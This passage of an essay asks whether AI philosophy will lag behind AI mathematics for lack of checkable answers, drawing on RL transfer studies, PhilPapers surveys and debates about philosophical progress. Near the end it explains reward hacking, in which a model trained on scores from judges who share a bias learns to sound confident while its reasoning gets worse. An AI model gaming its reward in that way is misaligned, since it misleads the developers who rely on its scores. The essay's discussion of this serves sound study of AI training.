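After four years the AI is better at philosophy, but its philosophy has fallen 28 points behind its mathematics. If *r* is the transfer ratio, the gap grows each year by (1 − *r*) times the gain in mathematics. So with any ratio below 1, philosophy falls further behind even as transfer improves it.

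The delay in years grows too. Mathematics reaches 50 points after one year and philosophy after three years and four months, a delay of two years and four months. Mathematics reaches 60 points after two years and philosophy after six years and eight months, so the delay doubles to four years and eight months.

Developers might also improve AI's philosophical reasoning directly, for instance with better human examples. In this case they would have to add another 7 points a year to stop the gap from growing. But a critic who thinks that transfer alone refutes premise 3 needs a ratio of at least 1.

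### What training in mathematics does for other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured something very similar to this ratio. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on mathematics problems alone, rewarding each correct answer. They then tested it on twelve benchmarks in three groups.

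The model's average score rose by about 26 points on the four mathematics tests, from 27.7% to 53.8%. It rose by about 21 points on four tests of other reasoning, which covered science, programming, planning and medicine, and by about 8 points on four tests of tasks that require little reasoning, such as following instructions. The transfer ratios are therefore about 0.8 for other reasoning and 0.3 for tasks that require little reasoning. Huan and colleagues' own index, which is based on relative gains, has almost the same values, 79.6% and 29.3%.

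The figure of 0.8 depends heavily on one planning test, ACPBench, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average gain on other reasoning is under 10 points and the ratio falls to 0.36, or to about 0.15 with relative gains. Two versions of the model trained to imitate worked solutions also reached almost 70% on ACPBench, so much of the gain there may have come from learning to answer such questions in the expected form.

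The versions trained by imitation did badly outside mathematics. One of them averaged 49.8% in mathematics, close to the score from reinforcement learning, but its average on tests that need little reasoning fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 publicly available models. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other areas, and those trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained by imitation. This helps the critics, because the asymmetry argument is about reinforcement learning with checked answers.

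However, all of these tests have answer keys. Huan and colleagues found that training in one checkable field improved performance on other checkable tasks, so philosophy might benefit less.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, addressed the question more directly by including open-ended conversation, which has no reference answers. They trained several versions of Qwen3-4B-Base by the same procedure, each on 5,000 prompts. One version was trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and its rewards came from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences.

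| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons with another model's answers that the model won, with a third model as the judge.

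Training on mathematics added 8.2 points on MATH500 and 25.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which tests conversation. The transfer ratio of about 3 means little because the base model started near the top of the scale on MATH500 and near the bottom on AlpacaEval 2. It was so bad at conversation that it could improve a great deal just by learning to give a proper answer, so the larger gain doesn't show that practising mathematics helps conversation more than it helps mathematics.

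It is more informative to compare the gains from mathematics training with the gains from training directly on chat. Chat training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 56.9 points, and mathematics training produced 45% as large a gain. On Arena-Hard, the figure was 71%. In the other direction, chat training produced 93% as large a gain on MATH500 as mathematics training did. Transfer from mathematics to chat, where answers cannot be checked, was therefore substantial but weaker than transfer from chat to mathematics.

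Yin and colleagues also found that the benefit of training on checkable questions plateaued. Another model, General-Reasoner-4B, had trained on 46 times as many of these questions, drawn from many fields, but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. With chat prompts, the score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000, though the runs with more prompts also had more training steps, which may explain part of the gain. The main pattern held for a model twice the size. When the team used a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rescore three of the runs, the scores were much lower, but the chat-trained model still scored highest.

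If philosophy responds to training on checkable problems as conversation does, AI would improve at philosophy a lot at first and then stop, while it could keep improving at mathematics by training on harder problems. That would weaken the critics' objection.

But the same experiment raises a doubt about premise 1. Chat training used no reference answers, yet it produced a model almost as good at mathematics as the one trained with checked answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness. Checking still helped on the hardest competition problems, which matter most for progress beyond the human level. The model trained with checked answers scored 14.3% on them, and the chat-trained model scored 11.7%.

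Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, are more pessimistic about transfer. They concluded that the skills a model gets from checked problems do not generalise to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. On three chat tests and one of creative writing, four models trained on mathematics averaged between 8.2 and 37.4. Models that Bhaskar and colleagues had trained to reason before answering ordinary requests, with a reward model, averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. (One of the chat tests has a scale from −100 to 100, so these are not percentages.)

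That comparison probably makes transfer look worse than it is. At least two of the four mathematics models had learned by imitating a stronger model, the method that Huan and colleagues found so harmful to other skills. A fairer comparison uses a single base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged about −5 on the four tests before further training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its average to 25.5, and reinforcement learning on chat raised it to 35.3. Training on mathematics therefore produced about three quarters of the gain from training on chat. This estimate is rough because different teams trained the two models, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the skills don't generalise.

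Bhaskar and colleagues also found that reasoning at length is useful outside mathematics when the reward suits the task. On the chat tests, their models scored 3 to 7 points higher than otherwise similar models that answered without reasoning first. The best of them had learned to list the constraints in a request and to revise earlier parts of its plan. A philosopher needs similar habits, but the model strengthened them by training on chat requests rather than on mathematics.

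Some checkable fields may be better to train on than mathematics. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one field at a time and tested them on the others. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Overall, mathematics was among the least transferable of the six fields tested.

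*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite result. It calculates the minimum accuracy a model is guaranteed to reach in one field after training in another. Of its four fields, mathematics was the best to train on, and training in any of the other fields improved general reasoning. The two projects used different tasks, so both results could be correct. If they are, "reasoning" has no single transfer ratio, and we can't work out the ratio for philosophy from the ratio for code or conversation.

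### New skills or more reliable old ones?

How far transfer can go also depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning capacity. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. In one comparison between 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was about 9% ahead on a mathematics benchmark after 128 attempts.

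The same thing happened on coding problems and problems with diagrams. In one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base models had reached at least one correct answer by valid steps. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create fundamentally new reasoning.

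If they are right, philosophy mostly gains a habit of using skills that the model already learned from human text. That could still be valuable. A model that finds the flaw in an argument one time in fifty might learn from training on proofs to look more carefully and find it half the time. But this kind of transfer would not take philosophy much further than imitation could. By the same reasoning, the training would not take mathematics much further either, so the gap between the two would stay small.

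However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion for training that follows a curriculum. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems at every number of attempts up to 32, but Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts before the base model overtook the trained one. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would change the result.

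Generating many answers to a problem is also far more useful in mathematics than in philosophy. If a model produces 256 answers to a mathematics problem and one is right, a program can pick it out. If you put Newcomb's problem to a model 256 times, it will probably recommend one box in some answers and both boxes in others. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the model would then have solved the problem, whichever recommendation is correct, but nobody could tell which answers to keep.

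Yue and colleagues did find that one method, training a small model on the reasoning of a stronger one, extended what the small model could do. But this method requires a stronger reasoner, and none exists yet for philosophy beyond the human level.

### None of these experiments measures philosophy

No experiment described so far in this section tests philosophical reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues come closest by using MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge quiz that includes some multiple-choice questions on philosophy. But they report only a total score for it, and a quiz of this kind mainly measures knowledge of the literature.

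The conversation tests are not a good substitute for tests of philosophy. A person who asks for a meal plan can recognise a good one, even if no program can, so conversation is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than philosophy. Training on checkable problems could improve philosophy less than it improves conversation, because philosophical mistakes are harder to notice. It could also improve philosophy more, because an argument about free will is more like a proof than a meal plan is.

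Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a base model on checked mathematics and another on good examples of philosophical reasoning, then having the base model and both copies judge the arguments in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. This would take fairly little compute, since each of Yin and colleagues' training runs on the smaller model took about three hours on a single machine. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* has separate tasks for understanding a view and for applying it, so researchers could also use it to find out which of the two improves. These tests would still measure agreement with experts, not whether the models reach right answers.

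*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) breaks reasoning into separate strategies and studies how they transfer, using artificial puzzles about functions that alter strings of letters. It cites earlier work in which general strategies, such as combining known steps and dividing a problem into cases, carried over to new fields. Training that targeted the strategies made models considerably better at unfamiliar tasks.

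Philosophers often divide problems into cases. The two-boxers' argument in Newcomb's problem, for example, treats the full opaque box and the empty one as separate cases. A model that has practised case analysis on thousands of mathematics problems should be able to set out this argument.

But one-boxers understand the argument too. They reject it because the predictor's accuracy links your choice to the contents of the box, and they think a rational person should take that link into account. Practice in mathematics would not help a model much here, because in mathematics a valid division into cases settles the question, whereas in Newcomb's problem people disagree about whether reasoning by cases is the right method. Training on mathematics may therefore improve a model's ability to carry out the steps of an argument much more than its judgement about which argument to trust.

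A similar split may appear in AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on unpublished research questions and asked the original authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

Engineering can be checked throughout, since code that doesn't work usually fails visibly. Deciding whether a finished set of experiments answers the question takes judgement. The agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the judgement, as we would expect if the asymmetry argument were right. But two projects are very weak evidence, and the agents could have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of experience with long projects. Judgement about experiments is also not the same as judgement about ethics or decision theory.

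### The part of philosophy that can be checked

Premise 2 is also too sweeping, because some philosophy can be checked. Philosophers sometimes prove that several attractive claims cannot all be true. Such a proof is as checkable as one in mathematics, so developers could reward a model for finding it.

Population ethics is the study of how the number of people and their quality of life affect how good an outcome is. A famous example, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, compares three possible populations. Each person's life is given a number for how well it goes, and any number above zero means the life is worth living.

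- Population A has 1 million people at level 100.
- Population B has the same 1 million people at level 101, and another 99 million at level 1.
- Population C has 100 million people at level 3.

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, perfect equality, and higher total wellbeing (300 million instead of 200 million). So if "better than" is transitive, C must be better than A. But many people find it very hard to believe that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

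If somebody wrote these judgements in formal language, a proof checker could confirm that they are inconsistent. A model could practise on thousands of such problems, with a reward for each valid proof, and might discover unnoticed conflicts between principles. A commenter on the Williamson post points to the philosopher Edward Zalta's work on formalising ontology, the study of what exists, where a model could practise in the same way. AI's progress in this kind of philosophy may lag little, if at all, behind its progress in mathematics.

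The checker can't determine which judgement to give up. Some philosophers accept that C is better than A. Others deny that adding people with lives barely worth living makes things better, or that "better than" must carry over from one comparison to the next. Each of these positions is consistent, so a program that checks for contradictions would pass them all.

A proof checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement captures what people care about. A philosopher may object, for example, that no single number can describe how well a life goes. If so, we may not learn much about lives from a valid proof about such numbers. Judging whether the statement captures what matters is itself a philosophical problem, and so is deciding which of many valid proofs are worth reading.

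Impossibility proofs are still progress, because they show that people can't consistently believe everything they would like to. But AI might produce these proofs much faster than anyone could decide how to respond to them. The checkable part of philosophy would then keep up with mathematics while the rest fell behind. Someone with the power to create billions of digital beings would know exactly which principles conflict, but would still have to choose between a population like A and one like C.

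## How did humans make progress in philosophy without checking answers?

Humans seem to know some philosophy, even though nobody trained our species on philosophy problems with an answer key. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, not correct answers to questions like Newcomb's problem. If humans do know some philosophy, then a mind can acquire philosophical knowledge without verifiable feedback, and premise 3 is false because something else can make up for the lack of it.

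Bentham's Bulldog supports this objection with a list of things we know but cannot verify. Some stars have moved so far away that we can no longer observe them, yet we know they still exist. He knows no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. We know the universe is billions of years old, rather than five minutes old with a misleading appearance of age.

Some of his examples come from philosophy itself. Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be verified by observation. Serious philosophers once believed this, but few do now, partly because the principle seems to fail its own test, since it is neither true by definition nor verifiable by observation.

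He also thinks philosophers know that average utilitarianism is wrong. According to this theory, the better of two populations is the one with the higher average wellbeing. Suppose a million people live in torment, at wellbeing level −100, and we could add another million at −80. The average would rise to −90, so the theory implies that creating a million people who suffer terribly would improve the world, which hardly anyone can accept.

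In his account, evolution gave us intelligence and intuitions because they helped us reproduce, and philosophical ability was a side effect. AI developers will aim at something much closer to philosophical competence, because they want AI that thinks clearly about important subjects. He therefore expects AI to become better at philosophy than we are.

The last step is the weakest, because a developer who wants philosophical competence still has no reliable signal for training it. The comparison with evolution avoids this problem, because competence that arises as a side effect doesn't need its own signal.

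### Are these only truths about ourselves?

Perhaps humans know some ethics only because ethical truths are facts about humans. If "cruelty is wrong" means roughly that we would condemn cruelty after enough reflection, we should expect to have some insight into it. That insight would be little evidence of how well any mind can do on questions whose answers don't depend on us.

Bentham's Bulldog gives three replies. First, our attitudes don't settle whether God exists or whether time really passes, so appealing to them can't explain progress in all of philosophy. Second, where the truth depends on our attitudes, it should be easier for AI to discover, because we can verify what we would care about under given conditions. Third, the claim that moral truths are facts about our attitudes is itself unverifiable, so anyone who claims to know it has already accepted that people can know things they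 can't verify.

The second answer is too optimistic, because nobody can look up what a person would think after a thousand years of ideal reflection. The third answer works against someone who claims to know that ethics is about us, but not against someone who only suspects it.

The first answer shows only that some questions have answers independent of us. The comparison with evolution also requires that we have found some of those answers, and philosophers disagree about how many we have found.

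### Has philosophy made any progress?

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, claims that humans have made none. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern campus. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and in biology he learns that living things do not arise by spontaneous generation. He is so shocked that he faints. Then he goes to classes on metaphysics and ethics, where he understands the professors and raises his hand to correct them.

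An obvious reply is that philosophers now know slavery is wrong. Dietrich agrees that society has progressed, but he credits activists and political leaders and says philosophers followed them. He adds that philosophers still cannot agree on *why* slavery is wrong. He thinks every philosophical question looks different from different points of view, that each point of view makes its own answer plausible, and that nothing forces anyone to switch. He admits that this explanation is itself philosophy, so he doesn't expect it to convince anyone.

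Dietrich overstates his case. He grants a few exceptions, such as John Stuart Mill on women's rights, and there are others. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, decades before Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle. Dietrich also counts as progress only true theories that a large majority accepts. But learning that a theory is false is progress too, and philosophers have learned that logical positivism is false.

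Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved even some of their most famous problems. One of his cases is David Hume's problem of induction, which he treats as a conflict between three claims:

1. A reasonable belief about the world either comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do.
2. Beliefs about the future do neither.
3. Some beliefs about the future are reasonable, such as the belief that you will not fly to the moon in ten minutes.

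At least one of these must be false. Hume gave up the third claim, concluding that induction (reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not) is irrational. Nearly all philosophers now reject the first, because evidence can make a conclusion probable without logically guaranteeing it. Stoljar therefore considers Hume's problem solved.

His other case is René Descartes's argument that the mind cannot be physical. Descartes held that matter is nothing but extension in space, and he thought he understood it well enough to see that thought was something else. His argument fails without this idea of matter. Philosophers and scientists later concluded that matter is something that fills space, and we do not fully understand what that something is.

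People still argue about induction and consciousness, but Stoljar says they are arguing about successors to the original problems. Similarly, a historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though she now has to explain the First. *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, a reply to Stoljar, disputes this and maintains that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century.

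Hume's case helps the objection more than Descartes's does. No experiment refuted Hume's first claim, so philosophers seem to have corrected it by thinking. But scientists helped to overturn Descartes's idea of matter with experiments to guide them. Neither solution would show whether a particular digital being is conscious, the sort of question that makes a lag dangerous in premise 5.

### How much progress?

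David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, takes a position between these two. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he says that philosophy obviously makes progress, and that the better question is why it doesn't make more. He measures progress by how far a field comes to agree on true answers to its big questions, and compares philosophy with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

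In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 open problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it, and they have come close on almost none.

The comparison is a little unfair because Hilbert was proposing research projects, whereas Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already lasted for centuries. Maslen (2024) concludes in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* that nobody can currently say whether philosophy makes less progress than other fields. Chalmers admits that settling the matter would take surveys of every field going back a century or two. Still, the difference between Hilbert's list and Russell's is so large that better data would probably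 reduce it, not eliminate it.

The best data on what philosophers believe come from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Its 2009 survey put thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in the analytic tradition, and about 47% responded. These are some of the results Chalmers gives:

| Question | Answers that philosophers accepted or leaned towards in 2009 |
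|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes 82%, sceptical 5%, idealist 4% |
| Is there a god? | No 73%, yes 15% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if everything has a cause 59%; yes, and so not everything does 14%; no 12% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Duties 26%, consequences 24%, virtues 18% |
| Does time really pass? | No 26%, yes 16% |

The remaining philosophers gave other answers, for instance that the question was unclear or that they did not know the subject well enough. Only seven of the thirty questions had an answer with more than 60% support. If one of the three theories of ethics is right, at most 26% of these philosophers favoured it. On the passage of time, which Bentham's Bulldog uses as an example, 58% chose neither side.

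In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger PhilPapers survey, putting 100 questions to a wider group and receiving answers from 1,785 philosophers (*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). For the four questions below, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* can be compared with the 2009 figures.

| Question | 2009 | 2020 | Share for the first answer among those who chose either, 2009 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 57%, no 27% | Yes 52%, no 32% | 68%, 62% |
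| Do moral judgements express beliefs? | Yes 66%, no 17% | Yes 69%, no 21% | 80%, 77% |
| Does judging an act right in itself motivate you to do it? | Yes 35%, no 30% | Yes 41%, no 39% | 54%, 51% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 31%, one box 21% | Two boxes 39%, one box 31% | 60%, 56% |

The raw percentages are hard to compare because the 2020 figures leave out people who said they were not familiar enough with the question. The last column avoids most of this problem by counting only those who chose one of the two answers. By that measure, the more popular answer's share fell slightly on all four questions. The 2020 survey included a wider range of philosophers, so the drop may not mean that anyone changed their mind, but it isn't a sign that philosophers are converging.

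Specialists agree with each other more than philosophers overall do. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that sorts the answers by field, 73% of 48 decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% would take one. Studying decision theory may help people find the right answer, or people who already favor taking both boxes may be more likely to become decision theorists. The post calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong", and they have no way to check the answer and prove otherwise.

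### What individuals know

Some philosophers may know the answers despite widespread disagreement. Chalmers denies only that philosophers have learned them collectively. Someone with a good argument may know that its conclusion is true even if her colleagues reject it.

Bentham's Bulldog, for example, claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

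If they repeated the experiment 1,000 times, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so some people answer one third. Others answer one half, because Beauty knew the coin was fair and has learned nothing she didn't expect. As with the average winnings in Newcomb's problem, both sides already agree on the frequencies but disagree about what follows from them.

Bentham's Bulldog is sure that the answer is one third, and he may well know it. But equally clever people are sure it is one half, so a developer couldn't tell which answer to train a model on.

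Most of what philosophers have learned collectively either answers smaller questions or shows that a theory is false. Chalmers agrees with Williamson that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, but says that this knowledge rarely includes answers to the big questions. For example, philosophers agree that a justified true belief is not always knowledge, as the case of the stopped clock shows. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that almost everyone accepts, many of the suggestions were refutations. One used the example of a perfect actor, who behaves exactly like someone in pain but feels none. The example refutes the theory that being in pain is just behaving in certain ways, but leaves open what pain is.

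Chalmers thinks arguments for positive answers rarely settle anything because an opponent can nearly always deny a premise without much embarrassment. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, which are much harder to deny. A philosopher who faces a strong objection usually revises her theory and keeps its main idea, so the theory improves but the disagreement stays as large as before.

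### The problems that left philosophy

This record may look worse than it is, because many of philosophy's successes no longer count as philosophy. As Dai's definition implies, a question leaves philosophy once people have a workable method for it. Isaac Newton called his book on motion and gravity *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, and psychology, linguistics and economics also grew out of philosophy.

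Suppose philosophers in 1600 had 100 open questions, and people have since found reliable methods for answering 60 of them. Those 60 now belong to the sciences, so a visitor to a philosophy department today would find only the 40 unsolved ones and might conclude that philosophers never solve anything.

The remaining questions are therefore hard almost by definition, but they need not stay hard. People had argued about motion for about two thousand years before Newton, and a sceptic in 1600 could have cited that as proof that nobody would ever settle the subject.

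Chalmers accepts part of this explanation but sees limits to it. The new fields did not always answer the big questions they grew out of. Psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled what meaning is. Even if we start counting in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy, he still expects much less agreement in philosophy than in the sciences. Finally, it can hardly be chance that these particular questions remained, so we need to know what makes them so hard.

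One answer, from premise 2, is that the questions that remain in philosophy may be the ones with no good check. The history of physics fits this. People argued about falling bodies for centuries, and agreement came after they began to measure how bodies fall. A critic can count physics among philosophy's successes, but much of that progress came from checking answers, so it doesn't show how far humans can go without checks.

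### Did humans really do without feedback?

Some commenters suspect that humans had feedback even on the questions that remain. In the discussion Forethought published with the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, one reader disputes the example of the stars, arguing that we believe distant stars still exist because physicists have used a great deal of evidence to build a precise model of the universe. In that model, the edge of what we can see depends only on how fast things recede from us and how fast light travels, and our position is not special. The reader thinks ethics works the same way, and that people make moral progress mainly by interacting with the world.

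Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, shows how much of this is right. Call the ordinary view *stay* and the view that stars vanish once they are out of sight *vanish*. The rule for comparing them is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if *stay* ÷ chance of the evidence if *vanish*)

Anything we could observe is equally likely whether the stars stay or vanish once they are out of sight, so the ratio in brackets is always 1 and the odds never change. We prefer *stay* because *vanish* needs an extra law of nature that gives our position a special role. No observation shows that the simpler law is more likely to be true in this case, but scientists who preferred simple laws have done very well in cases they could check.

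The reader and Bentham's Bulldog are each partly right. We can know something that nobody can verify, but we believe it partly because we reached it through a way of thinking that has worked in other fields. An AI could learn the same way of thinking from its training in science, though this transfer would have the same limits as transfer in other cases.

Experience teaches us something about ethics too. People who listened to former slaves learned how terrible slavery was, and a country that tries a new law can see how people live under it. But a slave owner could know exactly how much his slaves suffered and still think their suffering didn't matter. People also gain socially from holding views that please the powerful, whether or not those views are true, so feedback from experience is too unreliable to make ethical answers verifiable.

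An AI can read about the lessons humans learned this way, but nobody has yet learned any from living alongside a billion digital beings.

### Would a different mind end up in the same place?

Bentham's Bulldog himself raises another problem. Careful reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs more consistent, so a mind that starts with the wrong beliefs may stay wrong. An AI could accept average utilitarianism and its conclusion about the people in torment without contradicting itself. Humans reject the theory because that conclusion strikes us as monstrous. An AI might copy this reaction from human writing, but then it would be relying on our intuitions, which it would not have reached by reasoning alone.

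The comparison with evolution also gives us some reason to distrust our intuitions. Parents feel that their own children matter more to them than strangers do, and evolution would have produced that feeling whether or not it was justified. So if our moral intuitions are mostly true, either we were lucky or our general ability to reason has corrected them over time. Luck would give us no reason to expect the same from AI, so the objection depends on the second explanation. The lack of agreement in the surveys is some evidence against that explanation.

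There may be no single right way to do philosophy. In that case, human progress would only be movement towards what humans now approve of, and even movement without a direction can look like progress. Suppose a society's moral outlook is a point on a line, and each generation moves it one step left or right at random. The typical distance between two generations' outlooks is then the square root of the number of steps between them. The outlook of 100 generations ago is typically about 10 steps from today's, compared with about 5 steps for 25 generations ago and 2 for 4 generations ago. In any generation, people looking back would see their ancestors' outlooks move steadily closer to their own, which they take to be the truth.

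Moral history is probably not this random. Legal slavery did not end by chance, and people can give reasons for ending it that many of its defenders should have accepted at the time. But the example of random change shows that we can't measure progress just by noticing that earlier people disagreed with us. And if human standards are the only ones available, an AI that philosophised in its own way might not make what we would recognise as progress, however intelligent it was.

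### Slow progress

In the discussion of Williamson's view, Dai grants that humans seem to have some general method for making slow progress on a wide variety of philosophical problems, including some so confusing that we can hardly say what we are asking. He thinks we understand this method poorly and that it might not solve every problem even with unlimited time.

Human history refutes premise 3 if the premise means that progress is impossible without checks. But the asymmetry argument depends only on the weaker claim that nothing else produces progress as fast as checks do. Human history supports that claim, since people have advanced much more slowly in philosophy, where they lack good checks, than in technology.

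Some people explain the lack of progress in philosophy by saying that evolution didn't make us good at it. Chalmers replies that they would have to explain why the same isn't true of abstract mathematics. Our ancestors didn't need to prove theorems about infinite sets or solve Newcomb's problem, yet mathematicians now widely agree with each other while philosophers still don't. An obvious possible explanation is that mathematicians can check proofs.

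The difficulty of checking answers may not be the only reason philosophy progresses slowly. Chalmers lists seven possible explanations for the lack of agreement, including disputes that are merely about words, professional rewards for disagreeing, and questions that have no objective answer. He thinks all seven may be partly right. Governments and companies also spend far more on technology than on philosophy, which may explain some of the difference in speed between the two.

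Some of these other causes may themselves result from the lack of checks. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers have divided the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, as if they relied on each other's findings the way scientists do, even though many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert. A chemist can use another chemist's measurement because somebody could repeat it. A philosopher who can't check a colleague's conclusion has to work through the whole argument herself, which makes it hard to build on what others have done.

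AI could work through arguments far faster than a human philosopher can. If it made human methods in philosophy and mathematics a hundred times as fast, a century of work would take one year, and philosophy would advance more in that year than it has in any human lifetime. But if that century of work went like the last one, mathematicians would solve about ten of the problems on a list like Hilbert's, while philosophers would still be arguing about every problem on a list like Russell's.

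## Can human or AI judges take the place of checking?

Training may work with a signal less reliable than a proof checker, as long as it favours good answers over bad ones often enough for the model to improve. If philosophers, or AI models that imitate them, can provide such a signal, premise 3 is wrong about judgement.

A group of mediocre judges can be reliable if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each judge picks the better of two arguments 70% of the time. If 25 such judges vote, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

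Mistakes that all the judges share are more dangerous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging many ratings reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose one essay has a true quality of 6 out of 10 and another has a quality of 5, but the second essay's confident style earns it two extra points from every judge. The second essay wins by 7 to 6 however many judges score it. A model trained on these scores will learn to sound confident, and its philosophy may get worse while its scores rise, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

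Programmers can discover a bias that judges share by running the code the judges liked. But if philosophers share a bias towards a false view of ethics, they will probably mistake it for good judgement.

### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to produce?

Many people can recognise better work than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog says it is easier to know that Derek Parfit does very good philosophy than to do philosophy at Parfit's level. Carlsmith also hopes to use this gap to let the best human judges evaluate reasoning that no human could have come up with. If the gap exists in philosophy, judges could train a model to do somewhat better philosophy than they can produce themselves.

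Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, defined the gap precisely and measured it in creative writing:

gap = average quality of the answer a model picks from *N* of its own − average quality of a single answer

In one experiment, small models wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and picked a favourite. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the favourites with ordinary single attempts. The favourites won more than half the time even when the model had only two stories to choose from, and they won more often when it had more. The gap between favourites and single attempts was wider for the larger of two models.

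This is not enough for Bentham's Bulldog's argument, because someone who can pick out the best of her own drafts may still be unable to judge work better than anything she could write. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites more relevant evidence, that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. But it calls this gap aesthetic and notes that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively.

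*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that research on the gap compares producing an answer with checking it against a given standard, but in philosophy the standard is often part of the dispute. It also cites a contrary result from software testing, where language models were better at writing rules for what a program should output than at telling which of those rules were correct.

In Forethought's discussion of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, one reader says it is not at all obvious that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. Chess shows how the two could be equally hard. To know that a move is the best, you have to know that no other move is better, and that takes the same search as finding the best move yourself. Philosophy might be similar, because an argument succeeds only if every objection has a good reply, and each reply is good only if it survives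 every objection to it, and so on.

One rebuttal is that useful knowledge comes with reasons, which are far easier to follow than to discover. If the only reason to believe a move in a game is good is that somebody tried all the others, knowing it isn't worth much, because we learn nothing from it about the next game. This rebuttal is convincing for proofs but less so for the Sleeping Beauty problem, where anyone can follow the arguments for one half and for one third in a few minutes and still not know which answer is right.

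Chess also suggests that some philosophical judgements are much easier than others. If a move loses the queen, the opponent can show this in one turn, but nobody can show so quickly that a move is the best. Similarly, people easily recognise a counterexample like the stopped clock once somebody has thought of it, but they can't easily tell that a theory has no counterexamples. Judges might therefore be able to train models to find flaws in arguments long before they could train them to find true theories.

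### Ratings by experts

The simplest substitute for a check is to have philosophers grade a model's work. This assumes that they give better reasoning higher ratings, and that the model has no easier way to raise its ratings than to reason well.

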